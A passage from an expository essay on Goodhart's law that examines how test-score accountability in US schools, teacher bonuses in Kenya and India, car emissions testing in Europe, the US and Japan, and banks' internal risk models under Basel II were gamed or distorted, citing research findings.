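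A gap between scores on two tests measures inflation only roughly, because the tests may cover different topics and pupils may not try as hard on one that doesn't count. Both problems affected Jacob's comparison of the Iowa test with the Illinois state exam, which didn't count under Chicago's policy and reportedly put more emphasis on problem-solving. Chicago's scores on the state exam rose in 1997 and 1998, but they had been rising before, and after allowing for that trend Jacob found no jump to match the one on the Iowa test. If anything, the policy slightly lowered state exam scores relative to the trend. He still thinks other skills may not have suffered substantially, because scores on the state exam kept improving.

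Until about 1995, the state exam probably mattered more to Chicago's schools than the Iowa test. Newspapers published long comparisons of the state results each year, while the district paid little attention to the Iowa test. Pupils' earlier improvement on the state exam might therefore have reflected preparation too, and the slower growth afterwards might mean only that teachers had switched to preparing for a different test. NAEP is less prone to this problem because no school's fate has ever depended on it.

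### Gains that survived the check

The most useful estimates of what No Child Left Behind achieved use NAEP scores from the start. The law applied to every state, but it changed less in states that already had similar systems. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2009) compares the changes in scores in those states with the changes in the others. Propper and colleagues compared England and Scotland in the same way, but Dee and Jacob measured each group's change from its own earlier trend. For example, suppose scores had been rising by one point a year in both groups. If they then rose by one point a year in the states with existing systems and by two in the others, Dee and Jacob would attribute the extra point to the law.

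By this method, the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.22 standard deviations by 2007, enough to move a pupil from the middle to about the 59th percentile. Scores rose near both the top and the bottom of the range. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among traditionally low-scoring groups, but the law had no detectable effect on reading in either grade. A later paper by Dee and Jacob (2010), *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, again found that the gains were in the maths of younger pupils, especially disadvantaged ones.

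The method assumes that nothing else happened after 2002 that affected only one group of states. It would understate the effect if the law also changed schools in states that already had accountability systems. Inflated scores are a less likely explanation for the effect, since schools had no reason to teach to NAEP. In his earlier work on Chicago, Jacob remarks that children learn much of their reading outside school but learn maths mostly in school, which could plausibly explain the missing effect on reading.

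Test scores are a proxy for what parents and governments hope schools will do. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, studied how pupils at Texas high schools in the 1990s fared years after leaving. Texas gave each school a rating that depended heavily on pass rates. In schools at risk of the lowest rating, "Low Performing", pupils scored higher on the state exam and were later more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree. They also earned more at age 25. What these schools did to raise scores seems to have included some teaching of lasting value.

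By contrast, in schools that were trying for a higher rating, the pressure had no overall effect on pupils' later lives, and the lowest-scoring pupils did much worse in education and earnings (Education Next, 2015). The most likely reason is that a school just short of a good rating could reach it by excluding a few pupils from the count. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback had already found that Texan schools responded to the ratings by classifying more pupils as having special needs. A school facing the lowest rating may have had to teach its failing pupils because it had too many for exclusion to be enough.

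The same exam helped some pupils in Texas and harmed others, so it is difficult to say whether the state's system was good for pupils. This also complicates Jacob's favourable view of the cost of testing in Chicago. He put it at about $447 per pupil a year, mostly for the extra years that some pupils would spend in school. Cutting class sizes from 22 to 15 cost roughly $3,500 and had raised scores by about 0.20 standard deviations in a randomised experiment in Tennessee. The comparison favours testing only if the two sets of gains are equally real, and Jacob's own evidence from the state exam gives reason to doubt that. Teachers in Tennessee had less reason to inflate scores, because the scores had no sanctions attached.

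### After No Child Left Behind

Congress was already working on a replacement for the law when Deming and colleagues' results appeared in Education Next in October 2015. The Every Student Succeeds Act, passed that December, kept the annual tests but dropped the requirement for all pupils to become proficient by a fixed date. It also let states decide most of what happens to schools that do badly. In *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2017) urged states to use that freedom to look beyond test results. They distinguished accountability for outcomes from accountability to rules, to the market (when parents can choose a school) and to fellow professionals, and argued that each motivates people in a different way.

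The pandemic then paused state testing in 2020. Bellwether used the pause to review, in *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020), a system that had shaped public schools in every state for most of two decades. The move away from federal sanctions had begun before the pandemic, and it did not depend on settling whether the sanctions had worked. A state could keep the same exam and pass mark while greatly reducing the penalties a school faced.

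### Bonuses for teachers in Kenya and India

American researchers mostly had to estimate what would have happened without the tests. In Kenya and India, researchers assigned rewards at random, which makes cause and effect much clearer. *Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2012) reviews a trial of 100 primary schools in rural Kenya, in which 50 schools could win prizes for their teachers based on pupils' exam results and the other 50 served as controls.

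The designers had anticipated that schools might keep weak pupils away from the exam, so they penalised schools for pupils who did not take it. More of the enrolled pupils then sat the exam, but just as many dropped out of school as before. The penalty also let schools do better under the formula without improving anyone's learning. *Teacher Incentives*, the 2010 article on the trial, explains that most of the gains were in what the formula rewarded. Scores rose on exams linked to the prizes but not on unrelated ones. Teachers came to school no more often than before and set no more homework, but they held more exam-preparation sessions.

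In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) found much broader gains in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their trial covered a large representative sample of rural government primary schools, and the average bonus was only 3% of annual pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than those in the control schools. They did better on both routine questions and questions that tested understanding, and in subjects that did not count towards the bonus. PDEL, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, reports no sign that teachers gamed the scheme and no difference between the groups in how many pupils left the sample. The bonuses were three times as cost-effective as spending on an extra teacher or school materials.

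The most obvious difference between the trials is the exam. In Kenya, teachers knew what kind of exam their pupils would sit and could hold sessions to prepare for it. In Andhra Pradesh, according to *Teacher Performance Pay*, independent assessors ran the tests, and part of each test required pupils to understand the material instead of repeating a familiar procedure. Teachers there had fewer ways to earn the bonus without teaching the subject.

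The Indian formula also rewarded the average improvement of a teacher's pupils and set no pass mark, so a ten-point gain by a child at the bottom of the class counted as much as one by a child in the middle. The rewarded and unrewarded subjects may have helped each other, since a child who reads better can learn more from a science book. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best reward is larger when doing one task makes the other easier. Kenya's results on unrelated exams show no sign of a similar benefit, perhaps because exam practice does not carry over in the same way.

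Nobody has tried the Indian tests with the Kenyan formula or the reverse, so how much each feature mattered is unknown. It may also have mattered that the Kenyan prizes went to a winning school's teachers as a group, since each teacher could then rely on the others' efforts. Muralidharan and Sundararaman gave individual bonuses in some schools and group bonuses in others. Both sets of schools did equally well in the first year, but those with individual bonuses were ahead by the end of the second.

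## Laboratory tests as the measure of car emissions

Carmakers know exactly what test their cars will face, whereas the Kenyan teachers knew only roughly what exam their pupils would sit. Before a new model can go on sale in Europe, it must pass a type-approval test, in which a laboratory measures its exhaust emissions while the car follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The old pattern, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was last amended in the 1990s, and regulators began to replace it only in 2017.

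*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how the NEDC worked. A professional driver put the car through a set series of speeds and accelerations on a chassis dynamometer, a treadmill for cars. One run imitated city driving and another the highway. The laboratory collected the exhaust gases and calculated fuel consumption from them. Nearly all the carbon in fuel becomes carbon dioxide, so fuel use and CO2 are practically the same measure. A separate coast-down test, in which the car slowed down without power, measured drag from the air and tyres.

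Laboratory emissions matter only as a proxy for emissions on the road. Regulators use laboratory tests because road results vary with the driver, the traffic and, as *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* points out, side winds, rain and hills. A fixed test cycle lets two laboratories get the same result and lets buyers compare two cars. In Baker's terms, laboratory tests are less noisy than road tests but more distorted.

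For a long time little depended on the CO2 result, apart from the label in the showroom. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, which became law in 2009 and reached 130 grams per kilometre in 2015. Carmakers that left their fleets unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries, including France and Germany, also began to tax cars by their official CO2 figures.

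### Tuning the car to the cycle

Official emissions fell quickly, and the industry met the 2015 target two years early. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The records came from drivers' websites, company fuel cards, surveys and magazine tests. The average new car emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 39% more in 2017.

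Their longest series applies the gap reported by German drivers to the EU's official averages, in grams of CO2 per kilometre:

| Year | Official | Road estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Between 2007 and 2017 the official figure fell by 40 grams and the road estimate by 17, so a little over two-fifths of the official improvement was real. In the previous six years, the road estimate had fallen by only 2 grams. The rule seems to have lowered emissions on the road somewhat and the official figure much more, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

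Carmakers used legal means to achieve much of the progress that existed only on paper. The rules did not expressly forbid them to modify the test car, so they removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off side mirrors and roof racks, and over-inflated the tyres. A car modified this way rolls further in the coast-down test, so the laboratory sets the treadmill to resist the wheels less. Carmakers supplied these resistance values themselves, much as banks supply regulators with the output of their own risk models. Independent organisations measured higher values. Studies that Tietge and colleagues cite attribute more than a third of the gap to these values and more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory.

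The gap between test and road emissions also has more innocent causes. Nearly every new car has air conditioning, which stays off during the test, and systems that stop the engine at a standstill save more fuel in the test than in ordinary traffic. But the gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned and retested a model, which fits tuning for the test better than a gradual change in how people drive. The gap stopped growing after 2015. By then carmakers had met the target and the next one was some years off, and they may also have run out of ways to lower their test results.

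Reynaert and Sallee found a steeper rise in the Netherlands. They used 24 million fuel-card transactions by 266,000 drivers, mostly of company cars, and grouped the cars by the year each version was released. The gap was about 12% at the start of their sample in 1998 and almost 55% for versions released in 2014. It rose at every large carmaker. They estimate that about 65% of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the policy began were false. The rule put all carmakers under similar pressure, so the study had no unaffected comparison group, and Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive. But they could not think of a plausible alternative explanation, and the trend persisted after they controlled for model, season, distance driven and the age of the car.

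Each carmaker also had reason to follow the others. In simulations, the rule roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming when its rivals were honest.

### Who paid for the tuning

Reynaert and Sallee argue that most car buyers probably gained from carmakers' gaming of the test, even though Tietge and colleagues put the unexpected fuel cost of a new car at about €400 a year. They reason that a firm that meets a strict limit honestly must change its prices until enough customers switch to small, efficient cars from ones that use more fuel. Customers then pay more or drive a car they like less. A firm that games the test avoids this cost and passes part of the saving on to buyers.

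A simulation of the 2007 Dutch car market imposed a rule that cut average rated fuel use by 5%, and let carmakers meet it entirely by gaming the test. It assumed that buyers believed the ratings completely. Compared with honest compliance, gaming gave buyers lower prices and a better choice of cars, worth €232 per household. Buyers lost €17 because some chose cars they would have avoided had they known the true fuel cost, which left a net gain of €215. Without any rule, gaming only made cars look more efficient than they were, and buyers lost €24.

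Buyers benefited, but the climate was harmed. Average fuel use was 6.3% higher than under honest compliance, more than the 5% the rule was meant to save. People also bought 4.6% more cars because driving looked cheaper than it was.

The gain to buyers depends heavily on what honest compliance would have cost. If fuel-saving technology is as cheap as the EU's engineers estimated, honest carmakers would have fitted equipment that saved buyers more in fuel than it added to the price. In that case, gaming left buyers €375 worse off by depriving them of the equipment. Economists disagree about whether such estimates leave out hidden costs, so whether buyers gained or lost is less certain than the €215 suggests. In the published version, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) still conclude that buyers gain under a wide range of assumptions. In a companion paper, Reynaert found that the standard missed its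 emission target and did not improve welfare overall.

A fuel tax would have avoided the problem. Drivers pay it on every litre they buy, whatever the laboratory recorded, so taping over the seams of a test car doesn't reduce the tax anyone pays.

### Volkswagen's software

Volkswagen's fraud concerned a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides (NOx), which diesel engines produce and which foul the air in cities. American limits on NOx are strict. Removing it takes extra fuel or a chemical fluid, so a car that does so only during tests is cheaper or more convenient to run. Volkswagen installed software, known in American law as a defeat device, that recognised the conditions of a laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on. In ordinary driving, the software turned them down.

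The laboratory's instruments were accurate and the exhaust they sampled was clean, but the car's software reduced emissions only for the duration of the test. This was an automated version of what English hospitals did when they brought in extra staff for the week of the government's measurements. Even the most careful laboratory testing would not have exposed the deception, because the software changed how the car ran whenever it detected laboratory conditions.

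Road measurements exposed what laboratory tests had missed. The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to find out how clean European-style diesels were in everyday American use, which led to Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. According to the ICCT's summary, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them over set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested in the Californian regulator's laboratory, so that each car's road emissions could be compared with its laboratory emissions.

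On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Cars commonly emit somewhat more on the road than on the laboratory test cycle, but MarkLines' *VW and Diesel Emission Crisis (Part 1)* explains that this excess was too large to attribute to driving conditions.

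The company admitted the deception in the autumn of 2015, more than a year after the university's report. According to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), the project award was about $69,000. The project produced evidence of what may be the most expensive violation of vehicle emission rules in American history.

The recall covered more than 500,000 American vehicles, which owners could sell back or have repaired. Bishop (2021) checked the repairs in *On-Road NOx Emissions Evaluation of the Repair Effectiveness for Recalled Volkswagen Group*, using roadside measurements that researchers had routinely collected since before the recall. NOx emissions had fallen by 91% in fully repaired cars. The emission controls could evidently have kept the cars much cleaner on the road than the original software allowed.

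### Heavier cars in Japan

A carmaker can also meet a fuel-economy rule by making the car heavier. Japan's fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises, so heavier cars are allowed to burn more fuel. Suppose that cars under 1,200 kg must travel 18 kilometres per litre and heavier cars must travel 16 (invented figures). A car that weighs 1,190 kg and travels 17 kilometres per litre fails. If its maker adds 20 kg of equipment, the car moves into the next class and passes, though it probably burns slightly more fuel than before.

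Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this by counting cars at each weight. They found more cars just above the steps than would be expected without the rule, and concluded that the rule had made cars heavier. An early draft of the paper put the share of cars bunched at the steps at 10%. Heavier cars harm other people, for instance in collisions, and the draft estimated the resulting loss at about $1,500 per affected car, or $700 million a year.

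Both numbers on these cars' papers could be accurate. The fault lay in the target, which rewarded weight even though nobody in government wanted it to. According to E2e, a research group on energy efficiency, regulators varied the target with weight to even out the burden, because a single target would be easy for makers of small cars to meet and very expensive for makers of large ones. American standards vary in the same way with a car's footprint, the area between its wheels.

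The European CO2 limit also rises with a car's weight, but smoothly rather than in steps. In the version that Reynaert and Sallee model, each extra 100 kg allowed a car to emit another 4.6 grams per kilometre. A carmaker could gain by adding weight whenever 100 kg raised measured emissions by less than that. A smooth slope removes the sudden reward for crossing a threshold, but creates a smaller reward for adding weight to any car. Without thresholds, there is also no clustering of cars at particular weights for economists to detect.

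### Onto the road

European regulators have since taken several steps to fix the laboratory test's weaknesses, including a new test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later, and it still runs cars through a published cycle on a treadmill. CleanTechnica (2017) reported that the ICCT's researchers expected the WLTP to cut the gap roughly in half, but warned that it had its own loopholes, which could let the gap grow again.

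For NOx, regulators added the kind of road test that had exposed Volkswagen. Since September 2019, most new cars have had to stay within a set emissions limit when measured on real roads with portable equipment, so software that recognises a laboratory test is no longer enough to pass. The ICCT wanted a similar limit for CO2, but the compulsory road test covers air pollutants. Fuel use also varies so much with driving style that a single trip would be an unreliable basis for a fine.

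Noise matters much less across millions of trips. Since January 2021, every new car in the EU has had to carry a meter that records the fuel and electricity it uses. These meters provide an audit measure, as NAEP does for American schools. Tietge and colleagues had shown that averaging can work well even with data from volunteers, because individual drivers differ widely but the average becomes more stable as the sample grows.

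CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier* reports that, for the first official results, most manufacturers supplied data for less than 5% of the cars they had registered in 2021. The law requires the Commission to consider in 2027 whether to adjust each carmaker's average for its performance on the road, starting in 2030. Such an adjustment would give carmakers a reason to influence the meters or the reporting. However, they would find it hard to tune a car for all the driving their customers do without making it use less fuel.

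### The plug-in hybrid assumption

The meters have mattered most for plug-in hybrids, which have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains and an engine for when it runs out. A laboratory test can measure emissions in each mode, but not how often the owner will plug the car in. Regulators therefore assume the share of driving done in battery mode, called the utility factor. The official CO2 figure is the average of emissions in the two modes, weighted by the utility factor.

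*Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026), a blog post on the rule, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams if regulators assume that it runs on electricity 75% of the time, and 120 grams if they assume 25%.

The EU originally assumed that plug-in hybrids would run mostly on electricity. CarSifu's *Why plug-in hybrids consume (much) more fuel than expected* cites an official report that put their average emissions at 39.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre on paper and 139.4 on the road. For the car in the example, the on-paper average corresponds to 75% electric driving.

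The road average is harder to convert into a share of distance driven in battery mode, because plug-in hybrids burn some fuel in that mode too. Öko-Institut (2025), a German research institute, found that they use at least 2.8 litres per 100 kilometres on average, or 64 grams of CO2 per kilometre, however often their owners charge them. With that figure for battery mode and 160 to 180 grams for driving on the engine, the road average implies that drivers covered between a fifth and a third of their distance in battery mode. This is a rough estimate, but no reasonable choice of numbers brings the share near 75%.

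The Commission mainly blames drivers for not charging their cars. The campaign group Transport & Environment blames the cars themselves, which it says have small batteries, weak electric motors and big engines (*EU to End Undercounting of Plug-in Hybrid Emissions*, a release published by CleanTechnica, 2022). Öko-Institut's figure of 2.8 litres suggests that the campaigners are at least partly right, since better charging habits alone would not bring the cars down to their old ratings.

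The error also grew, from a factor of three and a half to a factor of six. LeRaffl, using the EU's fuel-meter data, puts the average plug-in hybrid of 2024 at 24 grams officially and 145 on the road. Between the two sets of figures, the official average fell by about 16 grams while the road average did not fall. This is probably because regulators calculate the utility factor from a car's electric range, so a car with a bigger battery gets a better rating whether or not anyone charges it.

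In 2022 the EU agreed to correct the assumption in two steps. The formula contains a distance, and raising it lowers the electric share that regulators assume for any given range. Öko-Institut estimated how far real fuel use would exceed the official figure at each setting:

| Rule | Distance in the formula | Average excess on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 km | over 300% |
| 2025–2026 | 2,200 km | about 100% |
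| From 2027 | 4,260 km | about 40% |
| Öko-Institut's own correction | 7,200 km | about 20% |

The first step took effect in 2025 for new models and in 2026 for existing ones. The second was due to apply to newly approved models from 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed to postpone it until 1 January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, and to keep the 2025 values until then. According to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*, the Commission wants to encourage longer ranges and give manufacturers time to invest. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges a "significant difference" between official and real emissions, and promises regular updates from road data after 2030. The proposal would apply retroactively, but member states and the European Parliament can still object. LeRaffl gives 8 December 2026 as the date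 of the committee vote.

This number matters so much because carmakers must keep their fleet average within 93.6 grams from 2025 to 2029 or pay a fine of €95 per car for every gram above it. Suppose a carmaker's petrol cars average 130 grams. If its plug-in hybrids count as 40, it can meet the limit by making them just over two-fifths of its sales, without selling any electric cars. If they count as 120, a fleet of only plug-in hybrids would exceed the limit by 26 grams, and the carmaker would have to sell electric cars to meet it.

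In March 2026, industry groups had asked the Commission's president for a freeze in a letter headed *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). Ecomento's *Neue Emissionsberechnung für Plug-in-Hybride soll erst 2030 kommen* (2026) reports that the German carmakers' association welcomed the delay but complained that it would end too soon for companies to plan around. Transport & Environment wanted the correction to go ahead. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency had already put off its own correction from 2027 to 2031, according to InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role*. Regulators can use fuel meters to find out that an assumption is wrong, but by then carmakers have planned their factories and model ranges around it.

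## Risk models as the measure of bank safety and loan quality

The utility factor for plug-in hybrids is an estimate that regulators wrote into the rules. Bank regulation depends on many more estimates, and since 2007 regulators have let the largest banks supply their own. The proxy here is a statistical model's prediction, as it is when developers train an AI system on scores from a reward model (a model trained to predict human judgements).

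A bank funds its loans partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, and mostly with deposits and other borrowing. Suppose it lends 100, using 8 of capital and 92 of borrowed money. If 5 is not repaid, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If 10 is not repaid, the capital is gone and someone else, often a deposit insurer or the government, must cover the remaining 2. Shareholders therefore tend to prefer less capital than is good for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum.

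Riskier loans need more capital behind them, so regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight before applying the minimum capital requirement. If that requirement is 8%, a loan of 100 needs 8 of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only 4 at a risk weight of 50%, because it then counts as a loan of 50.

Under Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, regulators set fixed risk weights for broad categories of loan. Ordinary loans to companies carried a 100% weight, so a bank needed as much capital to lend to a struggling builder as to a thriving manufacturer. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, let banks choose between fixed weights and their own models. Banks using their own models estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and a formula converts that estimate into a risk weight. The risk a bank predicts for itself thus serves as a proxy for its ability to survive losses.

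### The same borrower under two rules

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested these predictions in Germany, where 45 of the 1,603 banks studied adopted the new approach. Those banks were the largest and made about half of the loans. Supervisors had to approve each model before it could be used, so a bank moved its loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time, over about five years. During that period it estimated default risk for all its company loans, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only for the loans it had already moved. The estimates for the remaining loans worked much like an audit measure, since the bank gained nothing by lowering them.

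The German central bank's records of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012, show these averages for the 45 banks:

| | Loans still under fixed weights | Loans under the bank's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted defaults in the next year | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual defaults | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks underestimated defaults on loans where their estimates mattered, but slightly overestimated them on other loans. Under the new rules, defaults exceeded predictions in all five years, which included a downturn and a recovery.

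These averages could differ because banks moved different kinds of loan first. To address this, Behn and colleagues looked at firms that borrowed from two of these banks, where only one bank had moved its loan to the new rules. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because a default on one loan generally counts as a default on all of a firm's loans. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital requirement. For a typical borrower, that reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%.

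The formula also makes some understatements more profitable than others. It is steepest for the safest borrowers, so lowering an already low estimate saves the most capital. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new rules into four equal groups by predicted risk, and calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if their predictions had matched actual defaults:

| Predicted chance of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of predicted | Capital required per 100 lent without security | Capital needed at actual default rates |
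|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Honest mistakes would produce only part of this pattern. Sorting loans by predicted risk puts those whose risk a bank happened to underestimate into the lowest group and those it overestimated into the highest. Defaults should then have fallen short of predictions in the highest group, but they exceeded them there too. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risk than better-capitalised banks did for the same firm. With accurate predictions, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital in total, or 76% more than they needed for the unsecured part of these loans.

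The problem was worse in new lending. By 2010, predictions for loans made in the year after the reform were too low by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. A loan officer who doubts a firm's management, for instance, can leave that doubt out of the model's inputs. Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when those loans moved to the new rules, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered them, which supervisors would probably have noticed.

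Banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, even to the same firm in the same year, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Some of the low risk estimates may still have been honest mistakes. Suppose three banks put a firm's risk of default at 1%, 2% and 3%, and the true figure is 2%. The bank that estimates 1% can offer the cheapest loan and win the business, so only the lowest estimate enters the records. But this explanation fits poorly with the interest rates, because a bank that underestimated the risk would be expected to charge less.

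The evidence on interest rates is thinner than the rest. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only fewer than 12,000 of about 297,000 yearly loan records. A bank may also charge more for reasons other than the risk of default, such as weaker security for the loan. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and their results show gaming more clearly than misreporting. Supervisors, who had hundreds of models to check, did not see the interest rates.

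### A model fitted to more careful lenders

In the American mortgage market, a default model could fail even if nobody altered its estimates. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, most of which went to people with weak credit records. They distinguish hard information, such as a credit score or the loan's size relative to the house's value, from soft information, which a lender can't prove to anyone else. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that the applicant's job is about to end, or realise that a valuer has overstated the house's value.

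After 2000, lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, a practice called securitisation. The investors saw only the hard information. Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want to borrow the same share of the house's value. Sixty have secure jobs and a 5% chance of default, and forty have shaky jobs and a 25% chance. A lender that keeps its loans has reason to interview everyone and lend only to the sixty, of whom three default. A lender that sells its loans gets the same price for all of them, so it saves the cost of the interviews and lends to all 100, of whom 13 default. A model fitted to the first lender's records predicts a default rate of 5% for the second lender too, although every credit score is accurate. (The numbers are invented.)

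The real loans changed as this reasoning predicts. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans. By 2006 they accounted for almost 50%, which suggests lenders were using little else. Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, about whom soft information is most useful, and smaller for those who had fully documented their income and assets. A version fitted to part of the early period had an average error of about zero on loans from 1999 and 2000, so the model had worked while lenders' behaviour was stable.

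Falling house prices also caused defaults, particularly on loans from 2005 and 2006, but the model had already predicted too few defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues allowed for changes in house prices after each loan and kept refitting the model to more recent data, about half of the error remained. That half may include the effects of other changes in lending that the records missed. Commercial models had large errors too. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

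### Forecasts that change the risk

Danielsson (2000) warned of such failures in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, before most of these loans existed. He compared a bank's risk manager to a meteorologist, except that forecasting financial risk changes how people trade, while forecasting the weather does not change the weather. He drew a corollary from Goodhart's law that "a risk model breaks down when used for its intended purpose". A later and more often quoted version replaces "its intended purpose" with "regulatory purposes".

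Danielsson was mainly concerned with trading, where regulators based capital requirements on value at risk. At the 99% level, this is the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, according to its model. Suppose ten banks own the same bond and each has a limit on its value at risk. If the bond's price starts to swing more widely, all ten go over their limits and have to sell. With few buyers left, the price falls further, measured risk rises again, and the banks have to sell more. Danielsson thought that something like this had happened in the Russian crisis of 1998, when the models relied on data from several calm years. In this example, the banks are using their risk limits as intended, without gaming the measure.

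He was cautious about blaming regulation for this. A similar rush to sell had worsened the stock market crash of 1987, when regulation played no direct role. Banks also used their own models, so they did not all have to act alike. He accepted that the models were reliable in stable periods.

Value at risk can also be gamed because it ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off. A bank can make a bet that earns a little on 995 days in a thousand and loses a huge amount on the other five. Value at risk at the 99% level will not reflect those losses, because they occur on only 0.5% of days. Supervisors would find such bets hard to spot from the results alone, since models vary in accuracy even when no one is gaming them. When Danielsson tested a common type of model on market data, losses exceeded the forecast between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as they should have.

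In Germany, the models that determined capital requirements still ranked borrowers usefully and predicted which firms would default slightly better than the other models did, but their risk estimates were too low. The American model failed more seriously, because borrowers with a given credit score had become worse risks than earlier borrowers with the same score.

### Correcting a formula that people can exploit

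If people distort their data predictably, a statistician can correct for it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), published nearly fifty years after Goodhart stated his law, proves when such a correction works. In the paper's model, a statistician fits a formula to undistorted records and publishes it, and the next group of people can then alter their data at a cost.

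Suppose a lender's records show that each extra month of savings should add 2 points to an applicant's credit score. New applicants can overstate their savings by *a* months, perhaps by borrowing from relatives for a week, at a cost equivalent to ½*ca*² points. They gain 2*a* points, so they stop at *a* = 2/*c*, where the marginal cost equals the marginal gain. If *c* is 1 for everyone, each applicant adds two months and every score rises by 4. The lender can subtract 4 points from every score, and the formula then predicts as well as it did on honest data. An honest applicant would now score 4 points too low, so applicants keep overstating their savings, each at a cost of 2 points, to get the score they would have had if everyone were honest.

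With several characteristics, each with a slope β in the formula, the total error is the sum of β²/*c*. Many statisticians already use ridge regression, which limits the sum of the squared slopes to stop a formula from fitting random noise. This also limits the error. A statistician who cares only about accurate predictions will set a looser limit than is best for society, because other people bear the cost of the cheating. Hennessy and Goodhart also warn that cross-validation, the usual test of a formula, does not detect the error, because it tests the formula on records held back from the same honest data.

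The right correction depends on how hard it is to exaggerate. If the difficulty depends on the percentage by which people exaggerate, those with more savings add more months, so subtracting the same number from everyone no longer works. The lender must reduce the slope instead. In the example, it should publish a slope of 1 point per claimed month. Everyone then claims twice their true savings, and the score again rises by 2 points for each real month. In general, the lender should work out how people would respond to each possible formula and choose the one that predicts best after they have responded.

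This method works only if the lender knows the cost of cheating and that cost is the same for everyone with the same true data. German banks did not meet the second condition, because those short of capital understated risk more than others. Raising every bank's estimates by the same percentage would have overstated risk at the more honest banks. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) suggests putting less weight on data that people can manipulate, which reduces manipulation and makes the data more informative. Hennessy and Goodhart also assume that true savings predict repayment as well as before. Their correction would not have fixed the American mortgage model, because the relationship between true scores and defaults had changed.

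### Fixed weights have their own distortions

Regulators had introduced models because banks exploited fixed weights too, so the German results alone don't justify a return to fixed weights. Suppose a safe loan of 100 earns a bank 1 a year after its costs and expected losses, and a risky one earns 1.6. If both need 8 of capital, the safe loan returns 12.5% on that capital and the risky loan 20%. A bank with limited capital will choose the risky loan. If the safe loan needs only 4, its return rises to 25% and the bank prefers it.

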